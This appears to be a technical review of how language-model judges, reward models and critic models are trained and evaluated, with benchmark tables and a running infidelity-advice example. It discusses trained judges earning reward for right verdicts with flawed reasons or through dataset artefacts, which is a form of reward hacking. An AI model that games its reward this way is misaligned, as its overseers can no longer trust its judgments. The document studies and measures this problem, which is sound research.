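| 1 | Honesty between friends | 8 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 2 | Privacy and weak evidence | 4 | 8 | 0.35 |
| 3 | The friend's health | 7 | 6 | 0.77 |
| 4 | A chance for the partner to confess | 5 | 7 | 0.40 |
| Sum of all four | | 24 | 26 | |
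| Sum of runs 1 and 3 | | 15 | 11 | |

The runs split two against two, but B wins the plain vote because the runs that favoured it did so by wider margins. When the meta model discards runs 2 and 4, A wins. For a maths problem, this is a sensible way to remove bad judgments. But the meta model learned what a "correct" judgment is from preference labels, so in a contested case it may remove the minority's principles, which plain voting would still count.

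On the four benchmarks, DeepSeek-GRM averaged 67.9% with a single sampled judgment, 71.0% with a vote of 32 judgments, and 72.8% with the filtered vote. GPT-4o's reported average was 71.3%, so DeepSeek-GRM passed it only with both the repeated runs and the filter.

### Rewarding the verdict

DeepSeek-GRM and most later judges use an algorithm called group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each question, the judge writes several judgments, and a program checks each verdict against the label. Training then makes the judgments that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If Rᵢ is the reward for judgment i, its advantage is

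Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) sampled seven judgments per question and gave each a reward of +1 for a correct verdict or −1 for a wrong one. Suppose the label in the infidelity case is A, and five judgments choose A and two choose B. The mean reward is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each judgment for A has an advantage of +0.63 and each judgment for B has −1.58. Each judgment's advantage applies to all of its tokens, in the reasoning as well as the verdict. A cap limits how much a single update can change the model, and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. If all seven judgments agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the case.

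RM-R1 first classifies the question. For maths, code and other reasoning tasks, it solves the problem itself, then compares the responses with its solution. For chat, which includes safety questions, it writes and justifies a weighted rubric, then judges by it. Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning alone didn't reliably teach a model to write good rubrics. When comparing two lists of sickle-cell disease symptoms, a judge trained only with reinforcement learning gave weight to relevance, coverage and clarity, and preferred a list with dubious entries. RM-R1 gave accuracy the most weight and chose the other list.

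RM-R1 learned to write reasoning before judging partly from other models' examples. Before the reinforcement learning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote reasoning for nearly 9,000 pairs of responses. It reached the wrong verdict on about a quarter of them, and OpenAI's o3 rewrote the reasoning for those pairs after being shown the correct verdict. Chen and colleagues used Claude first because, in their experience, it paid attention to safety, while o3 tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety. A judge trained with reinforcement learning can therefore still pick up the preferences of the models that wrote its early examples.

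*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used no human preference labels. Each of its 22,000 training pairs contrasts either a normal response with a response to a slightly altered question, as in Self-Taught Evaluators, or a right maths answer with a wrong one. The judge receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. One version is rewarded only if it picks the right response whichever response comes first. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, this reduced the share of verdicts that flipped with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%. Another version scores each response alone, so order can't affect it, but it gave tied scores to 9.4% of pairs.

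GRPO standardises rewards, so rewards of 1 and 0 give exactly the same advantages as +1 and −1, as long as every judgment contains a readable verdict. But when Whitehouse and colleagues added a negative reward for wrong verdicts, accuracy on a test of 205 pairs fell from 48.3% to 42.0%. Much of that difference may be chance variation between training runs, which is a reason to be cautious about small gaps between these judges.

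### Where the gains fall

RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can see past style to content, reports each subject separately. Chen and colleagues give these accuracies, in per cent:

| Judge | Chat | Safety | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B (scalar) | 69.5 | 95.7 | 60.6 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.2 | 91.7 | 67.5 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted | 71.6 | 91.3 | 73.9 | 63.7 |
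| RM-R1, 32B | 74.2 | 95.4 | 91.8 | 74.1 |

RM-R1's advantage is mostly in maths and code. On safety, a scalar model a quarter of its size does just as well without writing out any reasoning. Training still improved RM-R1's safety judgements. On RewardBench, one version scored 91.9% on safety, up from 86.8% for its base model, and 95.2% on reasoning, up from 86.3%. The results on RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, favour written reasoning more. The same version chose the less harmful response in 80.9% of pairs, compared with 75.9% for the Skywork model and 81.4% for GPT-4o.

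J1, which was trained from Llama 3.3 70B, picked the right answer over a wrong one 72.9% of the time, compared with 65.7% for the base model. On over 10,000 human votes between chatbots, its accuracy was only 66.3%, compared with the base model's 65.9%. GPT-4o scored 67.1% on those votes, and a scalar model from Liu and colleagues scored 68.3%.

J1's accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs, though, rose from 77.6% to 91.9%. As with Self-Taught Evaluators, the judge improved on safety without training pairs meant to teach it about harm. However, Whitehouse and colleagues selected their models by overall RewardBench accuracy, so the 91.9% may be slightly too high. A large gain on safety pairs also doesn't imply that a judge is better at predicting what people prefer.

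The scalar model from Liu and colleagues allows a fairer comparison with DeepSeek-GRM because the two share a base model and compatible training data. The scalar model scored higher on human votes (68.3% to 64.7%) and right-or-wrong answers (66.7% to 59.8%), while DeepSeek-GRM scored higher on RewardBench (86.0% to 81.7%) and RMB (69.0% to 57.9%). Writing out principles seems to have made performance more even across benchmarks.

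### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

The main objection to this kind of training is that it rewards a correct verdict however the judge reached it. A maths solver that reasons badly rarely reaches the right answer, but a judge choosing between two responses can easily guess correctly. Suppose a judge finds the real difference in half of all pairs and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is 75%, and a third of its correct verdicts are lucky guesses. These earn the same reward as the others, so GRPO reinforces the reasoning in all of them.

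Flaws in the data can be a bigger problem than lucky guesses. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of the Skywork preference dataset, every rejected response contained a stray formatting marker and no preferred response did, so they removed that part. A judge trained on it could have earned full reward by spotting the marker and writing any plausible paragraph. Developers still reward verdicts alone because, as Pan and colleagues note in their survey, labels for final outcomes are clearer and quicker to collect.

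Three papers from 2026 measure the problem, all using HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people explained their preferences in writing. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to combine the annotators' comments into a reference explanation for each pair of replies, and then to check whether a judge with the right verdict had identified the same decisive points. In the paper's example, a user's presentation went terribly, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply but chooses it for its bullet points.

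| Judge | Right verdict (%) | Share of right verdicts with flawed reasons (%) | Right verdict and sound reasons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 79.9 | 12.5 | 69.9 |
| GPT-5, thinking | 76.0 | 11.7 | 67.1 |
| RM-R1, 32B (Qwen base) | 75.1 | 32.9 | 50.4 |
| RM-R1, 32B (DeepSeek-distilled base) | 73.2 | 50.7 | 36.1 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 59.0 | 30.6 |

RRM-32B is another judge trained by reinforcement learning on verdicts. Its verdict accuracy is about one point below GPT-5's, but it gave sound reasons for correct verdicts less than half as often as GPT-5 did. A policy model trained with RRM-32B's verdicts as its reward also got worse. RRM-32B's reasons were flawed for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with a third for the coin-tossing judge above at the same accuracy. This gap suggests that RRM-32B relies on cues that happen to correlate with the label, or that the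 check is rather strict.

These judges differ in size and base model, so we can't conclude from the table that specialised training caused the flaws. Lai and colleagues also trained two models on verdicts alone and compared each with the same model before training. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but its share of flawed reasons also rose, from 40.0% to 46.9%. The 8-billion-parameter model's share fell slightly, from 45.8% to 44.6%, so training on verdicts alone doesn't always produce more flawed reasons.

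Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, used a different measure. They split the human comments into separate reasons and calculated the share that a judge also gave. Training on verdicts alone reduced this share from 25% to 21%, and from 24% to 17% on a separate creative-writing set. The proportion of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, as if the judge had picked the winner first and then looked for something to praise. In the infidelity case, such a reason would be "Response A is clear and compassionate," with no mention of B's point about the evidence.

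The absolute rates depend heavily on the method. Lai and colleagues found flawed reasons behind 12.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared critiques directly with the human comments and put the figure at 26.1% for the same model and 44.2% for a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. Both papers find more flawed reasons in the RM-R1 family of trained judges than in the prompted frontier models, and this finding is safer to rely on than any single percentage.

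On value-laden questions, some of the reasoning that these measures count as flawed may reflect moral disagreement rather than error. Suppose the annotator preferred A because friends owe each other honesty, and a judge prefers A because the friend's health is at risk. The judge's reason is good even though it differs from the reference reason.

### Supervising the reasons with human comments

Wang, Wang and colleagues added the human comments to the reward. A wrong verdict earns 0. A correct verdict earns

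R = 1 + λ · R_reasons,

where R_reasons is 1 if the main points of the judge's critique overlap enough with those of the human comment, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ is between 0 and 1. A smaller language model, GPT-5 mini, measures the overlap. The human comment is important here. On 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, GPT-5 mini was right only 49% of the time when they asked it directly whether the critique was sound. When it compared the critique with the human comment, it was right 86% of the time.

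Most preference datasets have no comments, so the researchers also trained a model to predict this reward for the remaining pairs. They kept updating it during training, because its accuracy declined as the judge's critiques changed.

With the same 7-billion-parameter base model and data, adding the reward for reasons raised average accuracy over seven test sets from 61.6% to 63.4%. Accuracy rose on every set, by 0.4 to 3.2 points. The critiques changed more than the verdicts did. The judge trained with this reward used more than twice as many different adjectives and verbs as the judge trained on verdicts alone. It also wrote "comprehensive" and "clear" less often and "incorrect" and "unusable" more often.

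The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 73.0% on the same sets. RM-R1 at that size averaged 70.4%, but was trained on different data. The best scalar model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 71.8%. Prompted GPT-5, a frontier model that OpenAI has since replaced, averaged 74.6%, less than two points above the 32-billion-parameter version.

In a similar experiment, Wang, Liu and colleagues multiplied the reward for the verdict by a score for matching human reasons. The share of human reasons that the judge matched rose to 37%, and one-sided praise nearly disappeared. At 30 billion parameters, accuracy on JudgeBench's difficult knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding pairs was 82.0%, compared with 75.7% after verdict-only training. Accuracy on RM-Bench's safety pairs stayed at 93.6%. On creative writing, the judge matched only 25% of human reasons, barely more than before training. When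 the researchers rewarded the reasons alone, the verdicts stopped following from the reasoning.

Human comments make it harder for a judge to succeed by guessing, and they teach it the annotators' outlook in more detail. With verdict labels alone, a judge can earn the same reward whether it prefers A for reasons of health or honesty, but with comments it earns more for giving the annotator's reason. This could help a developer who wants a judge to follow a particular counselling policy, if people who know the policy write the comments. Comments from ordinary crowd annotators may narrow the range of considerations that the judge raises.

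### When the reasoning can be skipped

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on the same 9,000 or so pairs, once with written reasoning and once with only the verdicts. Reasoning made almost no difference on RewardBench (89.0% against 88.8%), but it raised accuracy on RMB from 66.9% to 72.0%. So reasoning can help in judging helpfulness and harmlessness too, at least on the harder benchmark. A 14-billion-parameter judge also kept improving as they raised its token limit from 512 to 8,192. But more reasoning isn't always better. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, which is known for its long reasoning, did worse on 300 RewardBench items than a much smaller 236-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned to judge.

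Lai and colleagues compared thinking and non-thinking versions of four prompted models on human votes between chatbots. Thinking changed accuracy by less than two points and sometimes lowered it. GPT-5 went from 66.6% to 64.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 69.2% to 68.7%. Thinking had a larger effect on the reasons the models gave. The share of correct verdicts with flawed reasons fell from 19.6% to 6.9% for GPT-5 and from 14.5% to 8.7% for Claude, although it rose from 24.0% to 26.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2. These results suggest that someone who only needs to predict an everyday preference can probably skip the long reasoning, while someone who will read the critique or train on it has good reason to use it.

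For small judges, it can make sense to skip the written reasoning. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model averaged 68.7% on the seven test sets that Wang, Wang and colleagues used. Their own 7-billion-parameter judge averaged five points less, even after they trained it on human comments.

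## Critic models that point out flaws

Anyone can check a critic model's claim about a particular flaw by rereading the response, whereas checking a score means grading the response again. A critic outputs only these claims, while a reward model writes its reasoning before giving a verdict. A critic can therefore fail by missing a real flaw or by inventing one.

### Helping people find flaws

Early work on critics assumed that checking a criticism is easier than coming up with one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with summaries in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), fine-tuning language models on critiques that people had written. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that the kingdom was in a video game.

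The researchers then asked people to list every flaw they could find in a summary, with or without eight critiques from the model. People with the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. Some of these could have been false criticisms that people accepted from the model, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and record what it was. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the criticisms valid when reviewers had help and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

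The same models could also give a yes-or-no verdict on whether a summary had flaws. These verdicts worked better than the severity of the model's critiques for choosing the better of two summaries, and larger models didn't close the gap. Models can apparently detect that a summary is flawed without being able to describe the flaw.

### CriticGPT and inserted bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code and added reinforcement learning. Contractors inserted bugs into Python code written by ChatGPT and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. To make the bugs subtler, they checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. Each contractor then compared several critiques of the altered code, rating each on overall quality and on whether it caught the inserted bug, missed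 other serious problems, raised trivial complaints or included invented problems. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-based critic, to score well with it.

The inserted bug gives contractors something definite to check for. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of ordinary flawed code was better, but agreed much more when they had a description of an inserted bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did far worse, and the researchers suspect this disagreement was the reason.

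On inserted bugs, contractors preferred the models' critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. The results on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself, and that a person had already caught once, were closer:

| Comparison | How often contractors preferred the first (%) |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against a person | 62.8 |
| Person with CriticGPT against a person alone | 60.4 |
| CriticGPT against prompted ChatGPT | 62.7 |

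The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. With CriticGPT's help, they caught about as many problems as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, though still more than reviewers working without it. They often deleted the model's comments and less often added their own. In a separate test on competition programming, an early critic didn't significantly help people pick the correct solution from a pair.

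CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same checkpoint, so comparing them gives better evidence about the effect of specialised training than most such comparisons. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times more pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT. But straight after reinforcement learning, CriticGPT could be less thorough than ChatGPT on naturally occurring bugs, because it had learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted ones. Part of this gap came from ChatGPT's longer training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT trained for a similar time, CriticGPT was more thorough and more accurate on naturally occurring bugs.

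The critic was also somewhat useful outside code. McAleese and colleagues ran it on ChatGPT training data that one annotator had rated "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who saw the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. This comparison somewhat favors the critic, since the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem, and a convincing false criticism would also lower a rating.

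### Missed flaws and invented flaws

A critic that makes more claims catches more real bugs but also reports more that don't exist. CriticGPT lets its user choose the balance. It generates 28 candidate critiques, adds a bonus for each flagged passage to the reward model's score, and picks the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus favours longer, more thorough critiques. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would produce the best training data.

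OpenAI's later code reviewer, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, deliberately misses some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers ignore a noisy tool. On their account, a comment is worth showing if

p · S − V − (1 − p) · F > 0,

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the harm from a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour and a false alarm wastes ten minutes on top of the checking. If checking takes five minutes, the comment is worth showing when p is above 21%. If checking takes half an hour, p has to be above 57%. A critic whose claims are slow to verify therefore needs to be right much more often.

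GPT-5 found many important problems but raised many false alarms when it had its default prompt and could read only the changed lines of code. It did better on both counts when it could read the whole codebase and run code, and special training improved the results further. So some of the trained reviewer's advantage over the default setup comes from better access. In use, 52.7% of the trained reviewer's comments led the author to change the code. Trębacz and colleagues accept more false alarms to catch more errors when a critic supplies the reward for training another model.

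*AgentRoboCritic* (2026) compares a fine-tuned critic with current frontier models at judging robot actions. Fine-tuning a 30-billion-parameter open model on GPT-6 Astra's annotations halved the number of failed actions that it mistook for successes. The fine-tuned model also identified the type of failure more accurately than every other critic tested except GPT-6 Astra.

### Rewarding the critic for the corrected answer

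Human ratings of critiques are slow and expensive. A cheaper test is to give the critique to another model, the actor, and see whether its revised answer is correct. *RefCritic* (2025) found that critics trained by supervised fine-tuning scored well on critique tests but barely improved the actor's answers, often because their suggestions were vague.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that using the revised answer as the only reward creates a different problem by making critics too cautious. In preliminary experiments on grade-school maths, the critic earned 1 if the revised answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The actor was right about 66% of the time without help, so a critic that approved every answer would earn about 0.66 on average without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. Critics trained this way spoiled fewer right answers but didn't get much better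 at fixing wrong ones.

The researchers also tried a reward of 1 for fixing a wrong answer and 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. The critic now risked losing only 0.2 by criticising a right answer, and it became too aggressive. With each of these rewards, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

Critique-RL splits the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 if its verdict on the original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, whatever the actor does next. In the second, the reward is

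R = r_revised + 0.2 · r_verdict,

where each r is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A penalty keeps the critic close to its first-stage version. A correct revision after a mistaken verdict earns 1.0, and one after a correct verdict earns 1.2.

With a 3-billion-parameter actor and critic, the results on the MATH benchmark were:

| Critic | Correct answers after revision (%) | Correct verdicts on the original (%) |
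|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 44.2 | 66.5 |
| CTRL, rewarded through the revised answer | 46.1 | 69.3 |
| Critique-RL without the first stage | 47.6 | 79.7 |
| Critique-RL, both stages | 48.6 | 82.8 |

Critique-RL beat CTRL, an earlier method, by 13.5 points on the critic's verdicts but only 2.5 on the actor's answers. At 7 billion parameters, the critic raised the actor's accuracy by an average of 9.0 points on three test sets like the training data and 5.7 points on two others. These gains are relative to an actor that had neither a critic nor a second attempt, so the comparison with CTRL is fairer. All these tests were in maths, where a program can check the answer.

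### Weaker critics for stronger models

A critic may not need to be as capable as the model it criticises. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a 1.7-billion-parameter critic that solved 40% of a set of competition maths problems. Its critiques raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75.0%, or two more problems out of 60. The researchers didn't test revision without a critique, so some of the gain may come from the second attempt. Saunders and colleagues did test this, and found that revising without a critique was a strong baseline.

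The content of the critiques does seem to matter, though. Jin and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model 16 attempts at each of a set of difficult science questions. It got at least one attempt right on 83.8% of the questions without critiques and on 90.4% with critiques from a weaker model. The figure was 83.3% when they instead reused, wherever they could find one, a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one.

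They also used weak critiques for training, after filtering them twice. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, the weak critic comments on each, and the strong model revises its answers. The first filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct. A useless critique can pass this filter if the original answer was already right, so the second filter checks whether the critique is relevant and useful as guidance. The strong model then learns without the critiques to match the token probabilities it produces with them.

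This training raised accuracy on an instruction-following benchmark from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. The paper calls the instruction-following test "alignment", but the test is weak evidence about moral judgment. The first filter also requires the correct answer, which people lack in the cases where they would most need a weak critic's help.

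### When the flaw depends on values

It takes seconds to check a critic's claim that response A doesn't include a question about how the user knows about the affair. Judging whether that omission is a serious flaw is harder, because it depends on how to weigh the evidence against the friend's interest in knowing. A charge of manipulation is harder still to check, because the pressure on the user may come from the tone of the whole response rather than any one sentence. McAleese and colleagues chose code partly because its flaws are easier to verify than those in open-ended dialogue.

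Developers could try introducing value-laden flaws on purpose, such as by deleting a sentence saying the evidence is weak or adding one that shames the user for hesitating. They would know where each flaw is, but whoever made the edit would have decided what counts as a flaw. A critic trained on such edits might also learn to ignore subtler kinds of pressure, much as CriticGPT learned to leave out rare kinds of bug.

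Critique-RL's first stage and the correctness filter for weak critics both need a right answer, which the infidelity case doesn't have. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) avoids this requirement by rewarding a critic according to the share of revised answers that a judge prefers to the original. But this passes the judge's values on to the critic. If the judge usually favours disclosure, the critic can earn reward by calling every cautious response timid.

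Saunders and colleagues note that where people's preferences differ, every answer may be open to criticism. A critic could truthfully fault response A for neglecting the couple's privacy and response B for keeping the friend uninformed. They also see an advantage in using a critic here, because people can rank the criticisms that matter to them without having to find them all. A counselling service could act only on the listed objections that its policy recognises, which it can't do with a single score.

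### Critics tested on harm

Few published tests compare trained critics with prompted frontier models on value-laden flaws. The most direct is *SAFETY-J* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which trained a 7-billion-parameter critic on about 19,000 English and Chinese exchanges. People supplied or checked the safety labels, and larger models wrote most of the critiques to fit those labels. For the test, people wrote reference critiques of about 600 responses, and a language model split the critiques into separate claims. Precision is the share of a critic's claims that are factually correct, and recall is the share of the reference's points that the critic also makes.

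| Critic | English precision | English recall | Chinese precision | Chinese recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B (SAFETY-J's base) | 73.2 | 55.7 | 90.6 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 89.2 | 60.3 | 95.8 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 86.3 | 61.3 | 93.4 | 69.0 |
| SAFETY-J | 90.2 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 76.6 |

SAFETY-J covered more of the human critics' points than either GPT model in both languages. In Chinese, GPT-4's claims were more often correct, but it missed many more points. The test favours SAFETY-J, because the model that did the scoring also wrote SAFETY-J's Chinese training critiques, and its scores determined which critiques later versions were trained to prefer. The GPT models are also long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about current frontier models. Auto-J, the general-purpose judge trained on GPT-4's critiques, had an English recall of only 51.3% at 13 billion parameters,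 below that of SAFETY-J's base model before fine-tuning. Training on general critiques doesn't seem to have helped Auto-J critique responses for safety, although Auto-J and SAFETY-J have different base models.

Other work offers less of a comparison. *CriticEval* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes harmlessness among its nine tasks, but it probably favours GPT-4, which graded the written critiques and drafted the reference critiques that people then corrected. *ThinkGuard* (2025) trains a safety classifier to write critiques along with its labels. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter critic looks for bias in the sense of distortions in a judge's verdicts, not unfairness to people. It is prompted to report bias only on clear, specific evidence. A rule like this reduces invented flaws, but it would probably make a critic looking for manipulation miss subtler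 cases. Tests of trained critics on unfairness or ethical omissions are rarer still.

Written rules can make value-laden flaws easier to check. Liu and colleagues had experts write 100 exchanges, each based on a specific rule, and label them as safe or unsafe. SAFETY-J labelled 59% of them correctly without the rule and 88% with the rule in its prompt. If a counselling service had a rule against pressing users to disclose secrets, for example, the critic could quote the sentence in response A that tells the user to speak up soon. A reviewer could then check that sentence against the rule without deciding whether the rule is right. The experiment didn't include a prompted frontier model, so it doesn't show whether SAFETY-J's training made it better at applying such rules than a general model.

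## Trained judges tested outside their training data

Developers mostly test a judge on the kind of data they trained it on, so the results give little idea of how it will do on other data. Huang and colleagues tested four finished judges, JudgeLM, Auto-J, Prometheus and PandaLM, on each other's test sets, deliberately misleading pairs, questions about harm, and new prompts. PandaLM is a 7-billion-parameter judge that learned from GPT-3.5's verdicts to pick the better of two answers. Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuned judges can't generally replace GPT-4, and their results support that for the judges of the time. Their explanation, that fine-tuning turns a language model into a narrow classifier, has weaker support.

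### Four judges on each other's tests

In the JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J test sets, the judge chooses between two answers, so the table shows the percentage of verdicts that match the labels. In the Prometheus set, the judge assigns a score from 1 to 5, so the table shows the correlation between its scores and the labels.

| Judge | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
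| JudgeLM, 7B | 82.4 | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.398 |
| PandaLM, 7B | 66.4 | 69.0 | 40.0 | 0.417 |
| Auto-J, 13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
| Prometheus, 13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus, 13B, grading each answer separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
| DeepSeek-V3, prompted | 79.2 | 76.0 | 57.0 | 0.734 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version), prompted | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

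Prometheus-13B again beat GPT-4 on its own test set, but on JudgeLM's it was only 24.58% accurate, compared with 84.24% for GPT-4. That is worse than random guessing, so the judge, which had only learned to score single responses, was probably failing at the comparison format. When Huang and colleagues had it grade each answer separately and then compared the grades, its accuracy rose to 54.24%, closing about half the gap to GPT-4. Whole-number grades tie fairly often, and a tie counts as a mistake whenever the label names a winner, so even the higher figure may slightly understate Prometheus's ability.

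The other three judges transferred much better, as long as the task stayed pairwise. JudgeLM came within a point of PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, and Auto-J beat PandaLM there by three points. The PandaLM and Auto-J sets have human labels, and Auto-J was within four points of GPT-4 on both. Changing the format seems to have hurt performance more than changing the data. On the Prometheus set, JudgeLM and PandaLM had correlations of only about 0.4, while Auto-J, whose training data included some critiques of single responses, reached 0.614.

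GPT-4 supplied the labels for JudgeLM's test set, so its score there partly measures agreement with itself. DeepSeek-V3 is a fairer comparison because it supplied none of the labels. It beat every trained judge on the two sets with human labels. Excluding GPT-4, it lost only to the judge trained for that set on each of the other two. A small OpenAI model, listed in the paper as GPT-4-mini, did about as well as DeepSeek-V3, so a general model that did well on all four sets was already available at a fairly low price.

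The four judges were trained on single exchanges and did badly on longer conversations. On MT-Bench, their accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for GPT-4.

### Polished wrong answers

The LLMBar benchmark pairs a response that follows the instruction with one that doesn't. In its four adversarial sets, the wrong response is also the more polished one, perhaps because it is longer or more fluent. The trained judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on these sets, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%. Guessing would score 50%, so a judge that scores well below that is favoring the polished wrong response. Even on LLMBar's ordinary pairs, the trained judges scored only 53% to 70%, compared with GPT-4's 93.5%.

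A judge with this bias would be a poor choice for the infidelity question, since it would tend to pick the smoother response, whether that response recommended telling the friend or staying out of it. But the experiment doesn't show that fine-tuning caused the bias, because Huang and colleagues didn't run the base models on LLMBar. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 may well have preferred fluent wrong answers before fine-tuning.

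### Toxicity and safety

Two of the tests concern harm. In ToxicChat, the judge labels real messages to a chatbot as toxic or not. In SALAD-Bench, it picks the safer of two responses. Huang and colleagues adapted each judge's prompt to the task, and for Auto-J and Prometheus they also tried the original general-purpose prompt.

| Judge | ToxicChat accuracy (%) | ToxicChat F1 (%) | SALAD-Bench accuracy (%) |
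|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM, 7B | – | – | 82.5 |
| PandaLM, 7B | – | – | 57.0 |
| Auto-J, 13B, general prompt | 87.7 | 51.2 | 71.8 |
| Auto-J, 13B, adapted prompt | 87.4 | 52.2 | 86.9 |
| Prometheus, 7B, general prompt | 81.2 | 61.9 | – |
| Prometheus, 7B, adapted prompt | 77.1 | 58.1 | – |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 95.1 | 80.8 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 94.5 | 82.8 | 98.8 |

The ToxicChat accuracies make the judges look better than they are, because most of the messages are harmless and a judge gets credit for letting them through. On F1, which also accounts for the toxic messages a judge misses, the trained judges score more than 20 points below GPT-4. They trail even though Huang and colleagues searched for the score threshold that best separated toxic from harmless messages for them.

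The comparison with GPT-3.5 is perhaps the most relevant to value-laden judgment. Auto-J beat GPT-3.5 on all three pairwise tests of general quality, by between 5 and 11 points, but lost by almost 9 points on SALAD-Bench, even with the safety prompt. Auto-J had learned to compare responses for overall quality, and that skill only partly carried over to recognising harm, whereas OpenAI had presumably put a lot of effort into teaching GPT-3.5 what counts as harmful. GPT-4 scored 98.75%, which suggests that most SALAD-Bench pairs are clear-cut, so the benchmark measures how well a judge recognises obvious harm. A judge could do well on it and still be very bad at weighing honesty against privacy.

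Huang and colleagues found that the adapted prompts made little difference and inferred that Auto-J and Prometheus had lost their general ability to understand instructions. This fits eight of their nine comparisons, which also include three tests of factual accuracy. In those eight, the adapted prompt lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 4.1 points. But in the ninth, telling Auto-J to judge safety raised its accuracy on SALAD-Bench from 71.77% to 86.88%, which couldn't have happened if Auto-J were ignoring its instructions. Auto-J had trained mostly on pairs, and SALAD-Bench is the only pairwise test among the nine, so Auto-J may still have been able to apply a new criterion when the format was familiar.

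### Reasoning and worked examples

Asking a prompted judge to reason before its verdict, or adding a few worked examples to the prompt, can often improve its judgments. Huang and colleagues tried both. JudgeLM and PandaLM answered in their usual format even when asked to reason. On PandaLM's test, reasoning raised GPT-3.5's score from 64.4% to 70.0% and GPT-4's from 75.8% to 77.1%.

The results with worked examples don't fully support the paper's summary that both techniques improve proprietary models by a large margin. Two to four examples cut JudgeLM's accuracy on PandaLM's test from 68.2% to 41.1%, but they also cut GPT-4's from 75.8% to 64.9%. GPT-4's drop was larger than Auto-J's, and PandaLM's accuracy didn't change. So trained judges aren't the only models that can fail to benefit from examples.

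Training a judge to reason didn't help either, at least with this method. Huang and colleagues retrained JudgeLM in three ways: with no reasons, with GPT-4's original reasons moved in front of the scores, and with new reasons that OpenAI's o1-preview wrote after seeing the scores. Accuracy on JudgeLM's own test was 82.7%, 82.3% and 78.0% respectively. On SALAD-Bench, which was outside the training data, accuracy at picking the safer response fell as the reasoning became more elaborate, from 85.6% to 75.2% to 72.4%. This is possibly because o1-preview was justifying scores it had been given, and a small model may have learned to write justifications without learning to check anything. RM-R1 found the opposite on its benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, with a much newer base model, so the JudgeLM result may not apply to current judges.

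### Have these judges become classifiers?

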